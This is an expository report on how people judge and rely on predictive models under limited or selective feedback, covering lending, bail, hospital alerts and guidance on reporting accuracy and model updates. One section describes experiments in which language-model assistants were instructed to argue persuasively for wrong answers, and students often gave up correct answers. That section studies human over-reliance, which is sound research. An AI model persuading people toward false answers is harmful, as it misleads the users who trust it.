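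The help that people receive after acceptance can also make worthless judgement look good. Suppose half of all applicants would do well without training, three-quarters would do well with it, and the company trains everyone it hires. A manager who hires at random will see 75% of hires succeed. If the manager also hears that only half of the rejected applicants did well in similar jobs elsewhere, without training, the hiring decisions will seem to have been good, even though the whole difference comes from the training.

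This is hard for the people making the selections to notice. Staff at the medical school in Houston could see that the students they had chosen were doing well. They learned how little their ranking predicted only when they had to admit 50 people from near the bottom of it.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth later called a learning environment "kind" if feedback gives people an accurate picture of the task, and "wicked" if it doesn't. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) write in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that people learn well when feedback is accurate, prompt and low in noise, and when they can see the features that predict the outcome.

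By this standard, weather forecasting is a kind learning environment and lending is a wicked one, because loan outcomes arrive late, are incomplete and depend partly on the loan's terms.

Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had symptoms. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing between patients. Many of the predictions came true because the doctor was spreading the disease, so more experience of this kind could only have made the doctor more confident.

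### Seeing outcomes only for accepted cases

Psychologists have tested what people learn when they see outcomes only for the cases they accept. In an invented example, someone judges 100 cases, half of them good, and is right 70% of the time.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 35 | 15 |
| Rejected | 15 | 35 |

The person sees only the top row. If they treated the accepted cases as typical, they would conclude that 70% of all cases are good and would probably start accepting too many. If they assumed that every rejection was right, they would conclude that only 35% are good and would probably accept too few. Under that assumption, they would also believe that 85 of the 100 decisions were correct, when only 70 were.

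Elwin and colleagues (2007) found in *Constructivist Coding* that selective feedback did not make people's decisions worse. People seemed to reconstruct their experience from what they knew about the task in general, mentally filling in outcomes they had never observed. This resembles what lenders do when they count refused applicants as defaulters.

In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012), participants used several cues to decide whether to accept each case. The base rate of good cases was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants learned the outcome of every case, and others learned it only when they accepted the case. Those who always learned the outcome did best, but the difference was small after 300 practice decisions.

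When 50% or 80% of cases were good, participants who saw outcomes only for accepted cases accepted fewer than the others did. When 20% were good, they eventually accepted about as many but took longer to reach that level. We would roughly expect this if people assume that their rejections were right, because that assumption is closer to the truth when most cases are bad. The researchers' simulations also suggested overconfidence about decisions that received no feedback.

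People fill in missing outcomes in different ways. In three experiments published in 2024, many participants seemed to compare each new case with similar ones they remembered, and most of them assumed bad outcomes for the cases they had rejected. Almost as many seemed to reason from a general idea of how good and bad cases arise, and to allow for having seen only some of the cases. Participants tended to stick to one approach across tasks, but relied more on remembered cases when they were less sure how the task worked.

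Filling in outcomes does limited harm when a person's judgement is already fairly good. In the table, 35 of the 50 rejected cases are bad, as assumed. People who accept too many cases also get some correction, because they see many failures. Nothing they see tells them when they are accepting too few, which may be why the participants did so.

Einhorn and Hogarth were mainly concerned with confidence, so these results don't refute them. A person who tosses a coin for each of the 100 cases will be right about 50 times, but will count about 75 successes if they assume that every rejection was correct. The participants in these experiments also got more practice than most lenders or employers get, because they made hundreds of decisions in a stable task and learned the available outcomes immediately.

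### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

The same difficulty arises when people decide how far to rely on a model. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) suspected that people who see no outcomes would trust a model that agreed with them.

In the first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The first 20 were cases that most people felt confident about. Everyone made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer, but nobody learned the outcome. The three models agreed with the usual human answer in 40%, 70% and 100% of these cases, but each was right in 14 of the 20.

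The models then made identical predictions for ten harder cases. People who had seen the model agree with them more often were more likely to switch to its answer, whether or not that answer was right. Switching differed by about half a standard deviation between the highest and lowest levels of agreement. People also thought the model that agreed with them was more accurate.

This result is more worrying because people could have learned most from the model they relied on least. Most people were confidently wrong about six of the first 20 cases. The model that always agreed with them repeated all six mistakes. The model that agreed least, which they relied on least, got all six right but made six mistakes of its own in cases that people usually got right.

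In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. How much they relied on the model then depended on that figure, and the level of agreement no longer had a significant effect.

By contrast, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, and found that agreement with a model had little influence on how much they relied on it. Agreement did make them more confident in their predictions, but only if they had not seen outcomes. The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement in cases that people found hard, where a model that disagrees is less likely to seem obviously wrong. They also told participants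 that the model was well calibrated, so participants may have had less need to judge it by whether it agreed with them.

Agreement is an especially poor guide when the population has changed. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people relied on a model when the mix of cases differed from its training data. People relied on it more for the unfamiliar kinds of cases, where its predictions were less trustworthy. One plausible reason is that people are also less sure of themselves in such cases, and so more willing to take advice.

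### Why outcomes can mislead people about a risk score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested whether showing people the outcomes would solve these problems. They asked 1,156 members of the public to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant saw 40 cases and estimated the risk from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The accuracy score was 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so higher was better.

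| What participants saw | Score, defendants | Score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The model's estimate, then the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The case, then the model's estimate after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model's estimates with no human changes | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing each outcome made people less accurate. When they made predictions about defendants, it cancelled out almost all the benefit of having the model. After the first outcome, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, presumably because the "right answer" they saw was always one or the other. In the bail task, 43% of first estimates matched the model's, compared with an average of 26% for the remaining cases.

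This was a mistake. If a defendant's risk is 30%, an estimate of 30% has an expected score of 0.79, while an estimate of 0% has an expected score of 0.70. The 0% estimate looks perfect seven times out of ten and does very badly the other three. People apparently treated a single outcome as a correction to the risk estimate, although one outcome is little evidence of whether an estimate was right.

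After the 40 cases, Green and Chen asked participants how accurate they thought the model was. Participants who had seen it perform better did not rate it higher in any condition, and in some conditions they rated it lower. Their confidence in their own estimates was no better a guide to how accurate those estimates were.

This was a difficult test, though. Everyone in a task used the same model, and its apparent accuracy varied only because participants saw different samples of 40 cases. Most participants also never saw an outcome, so they had little basis for judging accuracy. The result is good evidence that people can't detect modest differences in accuracy from a few dozen cases, but it doesn't show that they would fail to notice a very bad model.

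### Learning to correct a model's confidence

People learn much faster when outcomes depend less on chance. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's guess about which colour of dots was most common in an animation, along with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the guess was right and found out at once. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help them.

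The AI was right half the time in every version of the task, but the versions differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy. The overconfident version was typically about 88% confident when right and 50% confident when wrong. People correctly judged whether its answers were right 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 trials and 87% of the time in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident AI, improving from 62% to 88%.

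People had more trouble with an AI that was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69% on average, but 44% of participants did not learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. People seem able to learn that "80% confident" means something lower, but many can't easily accept that higher confidence means the AI is more likely to be wrong.

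These results differ from Green and Chen's partly because outcomes in the dots task were more informative. Someone who knew the pattern in that task could correctly judge about 97% of the AI's answers, so a mistake usually meant that the participant's rule was wrong. In the lending and bail tasks, even someone who knew the exact risk would often see the less likely outcome. Most decisions that risk models support are more like lending than the dots task.

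### Evidence from 74 studies

Experiments that didn't show participants any outcomes have strongly influenced views on whether people work well with AI. A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI advice did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues re-examined the same studies to see whether participants had a fair chance to learn.

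A typical study among the 74 gave people one session with 30 cases and no practice, and did not show them the outcomes. Only ten studies had any conditions in which people saw outcomes, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

Berger and colleagues compared the human–AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and measured the difference in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

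| Participants saw | Average difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Outcomes | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no outcomes | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and outcomes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows are subsets of the first two. The clearest finding is that people did badly when they saw the AI's explanations but never learned whether it was right. An explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing, and people need to see outcomes to find out when that has happened. The evidence that outcomes help is weaker, because the bottom row represents only 24 results and its interval includes zero.

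None of the 74 studies randomly chose which participants saw outcomes, so the studies that showed them may also have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Green and Chen did assign feedback at random, and it made people less accurate. The two findings are compatible if outcomes help in tasks with a clear right answer, such as classifying an image, but can mislead people when they estimate a risk.

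### Following an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported experiments that varied feedback at random. The assistants were language models that argued for an answer in conversation, not models that gave a risk score, but the experiments are still the most direct test of whether people can tell a good adviser from a bad one without seeing outcomes.

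In the main experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Each student then got advice on five of the questions. For the first four, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. Some students had a conversation of up to five minutes with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint.

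The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave in.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
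| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students learned to distrust the bad assistant when they got feedback. Without feedback, they found the assistant that had been wrong four times at least as persuasive as the one that had been right, though the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

After seeing the assistant succeed four times, 67% of these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The assistant's good record was a reason to listen to it, but it also left them vulnerable to its next mistake. A doctor who has seen a model do well for months faces the same risk when an unusual patient arrives.

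Students were easier to persuade when they were unsure of their answers. Earlier experiments ended with a question on which students had little confidence. An assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of the students who hadn't received feedback. It also persuaded 61% of those who had, even though they knew about the mistakes and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

People without feedback noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of the main experiment, they accepted 81% of true answers that contradicted their own, but only 48% of false ones. They apparently rejected claims they were confident were wrong, without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. So a user who often overrides a model for good reason may still trust it too much in the next case.

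Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an assistant mostly started high and fell when they learned of its mistakes. They had expected trust to grow as the assistant proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the assistant persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. If users never see outcomes, they may keep trusting a model more than its accuracy warrants.

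The experiments had limits. The participants had no financial reason to answer correctly and had only five short conversations. The researchers had told the assistants, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (both from 2025), to argue for a particular answer. An ordinary model's mistakes are accidental and mixed in with correct predictions, which probably makes them harder to spot than four wrong answers in a row.

### From the laboratory to loan officers and doctors

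Almost all of this evidence comes from students and members of the public. Experts may notice errors that others would miss. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed thinking hard were harder to persuade, and people who said they knew more about a subject were not. Few participants had advanced knowledge, so this is only weak evidence of how professionals would behave.

Feedback can also take much longer in practice than it did in the experiments. The experimenters gave it within seconds, while a loan officer may wait two years after approving an application to learn the result. By then the officer has made thousands of other decisions and may not remember what the model recommended. The lender may also have replaced the model.

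Rare outcomes would make learning slower still. Suppose a doctor sees 500 patients in a year and five of them deteriorate. If the model catches only half of such cases on average, there is a 19% chance that it will catch at least four of the five. The doctor could then reasonably think its sensitivity is 80%. If ten doctors pooled their cases, they would have 50 events, and a mistake of that size would be very unlikely.

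The most important gap is the lack of research on selective feedback about a model. In the research on accepted cases, people had no model to help them, and in the experiments on models, they saw either every outcome or none. A loan officer who uses a model sees the outcomes of only some of its recommendations, and which outcomes are missing depends on what the model advised.

Suppose 160 of the 400 applicants refused by the lender in the earlier example would have defaulted. The model then made 300 mistakes: 60 borrowers who defaulted and 240 refused applicants who would have repaid. The loan officers see only the 60 defaults, where the model was too lenient, so they may be tempted to become stricter, even though the model was too strict in four-fifths of its mistakes.

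Doctors who respond to alerts could mistake a model's successes for false alarms. In the hospital example, staff would think that 160 of the 200 alerts were false, although 60 of those 160 patients stayed well only because they were treated. If doctors start to ignore the model for that reason, patients will lose that protection.

According to Green and Chen, judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode risk scores that recommended release, and relied on the scores less over time. Judges hear about released defendants who commit new crimes, but they never learn which detained defendants would not have. This could make any lenient score look worse to them as they gain experience. Judges also have other reasons to avoid releasing people, including bad publicity, and the Kentucky and Virginia studies can't separate the two explanations.

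### Reporting accuracy to users

Since people learn so little from their own cases, an institution needs to tell them how accurate its model is. The second experiment by Lu and Yin suggests that they will listen. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, also found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe. An institution therefore can't assume that a figure it publishes once will outweigh what users see every day.

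None of these experiments compared ways of reporting a risk model's accuracy to professionals, so what follows is partly inferred from the mistakes people make.

Users need to know what a score means, and they can't learn that from a single accuracy figure. "Of 60 patients scored 30%, 18 had the disease" is easier to apply to the next patient than an AUC of 0.74. It also helps users avoid the mistake that Green and Chen observed, because they can see that a score of 30% can be right even though most patients with that score turn out to be healthy. For the same reason, reporting outcomes in groups is probably better than notifying users about each case.

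The report should include the cases that users don't see. A lender could tell its loan officers: "Of the 600 applicants we accepted, 60 defaulted. We also lent to 40 of the 400 that the model would have refused, chosen at random, and 24 of them repaid." The officers would then know that the model makes two kinds of mistake, accepting some people who default and refusing some who would repay. If the lender has no random sample, it should say how many outcomes are missing and give a range of possible results.

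When decisions change outcomes, users need to know what happens both with and without the model's prediction. The hospital could report that 20% of flagged patients deteriorated when doctors saw the alert, compared with 50% when it withheld the alert at random. Staff see the first rate on the ward, but they need the second to know that the alerts are worth acting on.

The report should also give the time and place of the outcomes, because an accuracy figure from another hospital or an earlier year may not apply. It should list the kinds of cases the model handles badly, because a good overall record can make people less careful about them, as the students who gave up correct answers showed.

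An institution shouldn't rely on explanations of individual predictions in place of outcomes, because people who saw explanations but no outcomes did badly. Asking users for their own estimate before they see the model's is more promising. In Green and Chen's experiment, this approach produced the best results of any tested in both tasks, although the gain over showing only the model's estimate was small. It also records users' unaided estimates, so the institution can later compare their accuracy with the model's.

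### After an update

Updating a model can make its users' knowledge of it out of date. Suppose doctors use the model from the first example in this report, in which 55% of patients with a score of 70% had the disease. The doctors learn to treat a score of 70% as if it were 55%. The hospital then recalibrates the model so that these patients get the correct score of 55%. If the doctors keep making the same adjustment, they will treat 55% as about 39%, and their decisions may be worse than before the update until they notice the change.

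Li and Steyvers's results suggest that people could adjust to such a shift within a few dozen cases if they saw every outcome immediately. If outcomes were delayed or missing, it could take years. The hospital should therefore tell doctors before the change that the old scores were too high and by how much, and that they should stop correcting for this.

Retraining raises a different problem, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may make them on different kinds of cases. Suppose staff know that a model is unreliable when a test result is missing. They check those cases, catch every mistake and accept its other predictions unchecked.

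| | Cases | Old model's mistakes | New model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result missing, so staff check | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| All other cases | 800 | 20 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |

The new model is right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the old one. But the number of mistakes that nobody catches rises from 20 to 50, because staff still check the kinds of cases the old model got wrong. A truthful announcement that accuracy had improved by three percentage points would encourage them to keep doing so.

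To prevent this, the institution can run the old and new models on the same past cases before the switch and look for cases that only the old model got right. If these cases have something in common, users need to know what it is. If they don't, staff could check a random sample of all predictions for the first few months, including the kinds they had learned to trust.
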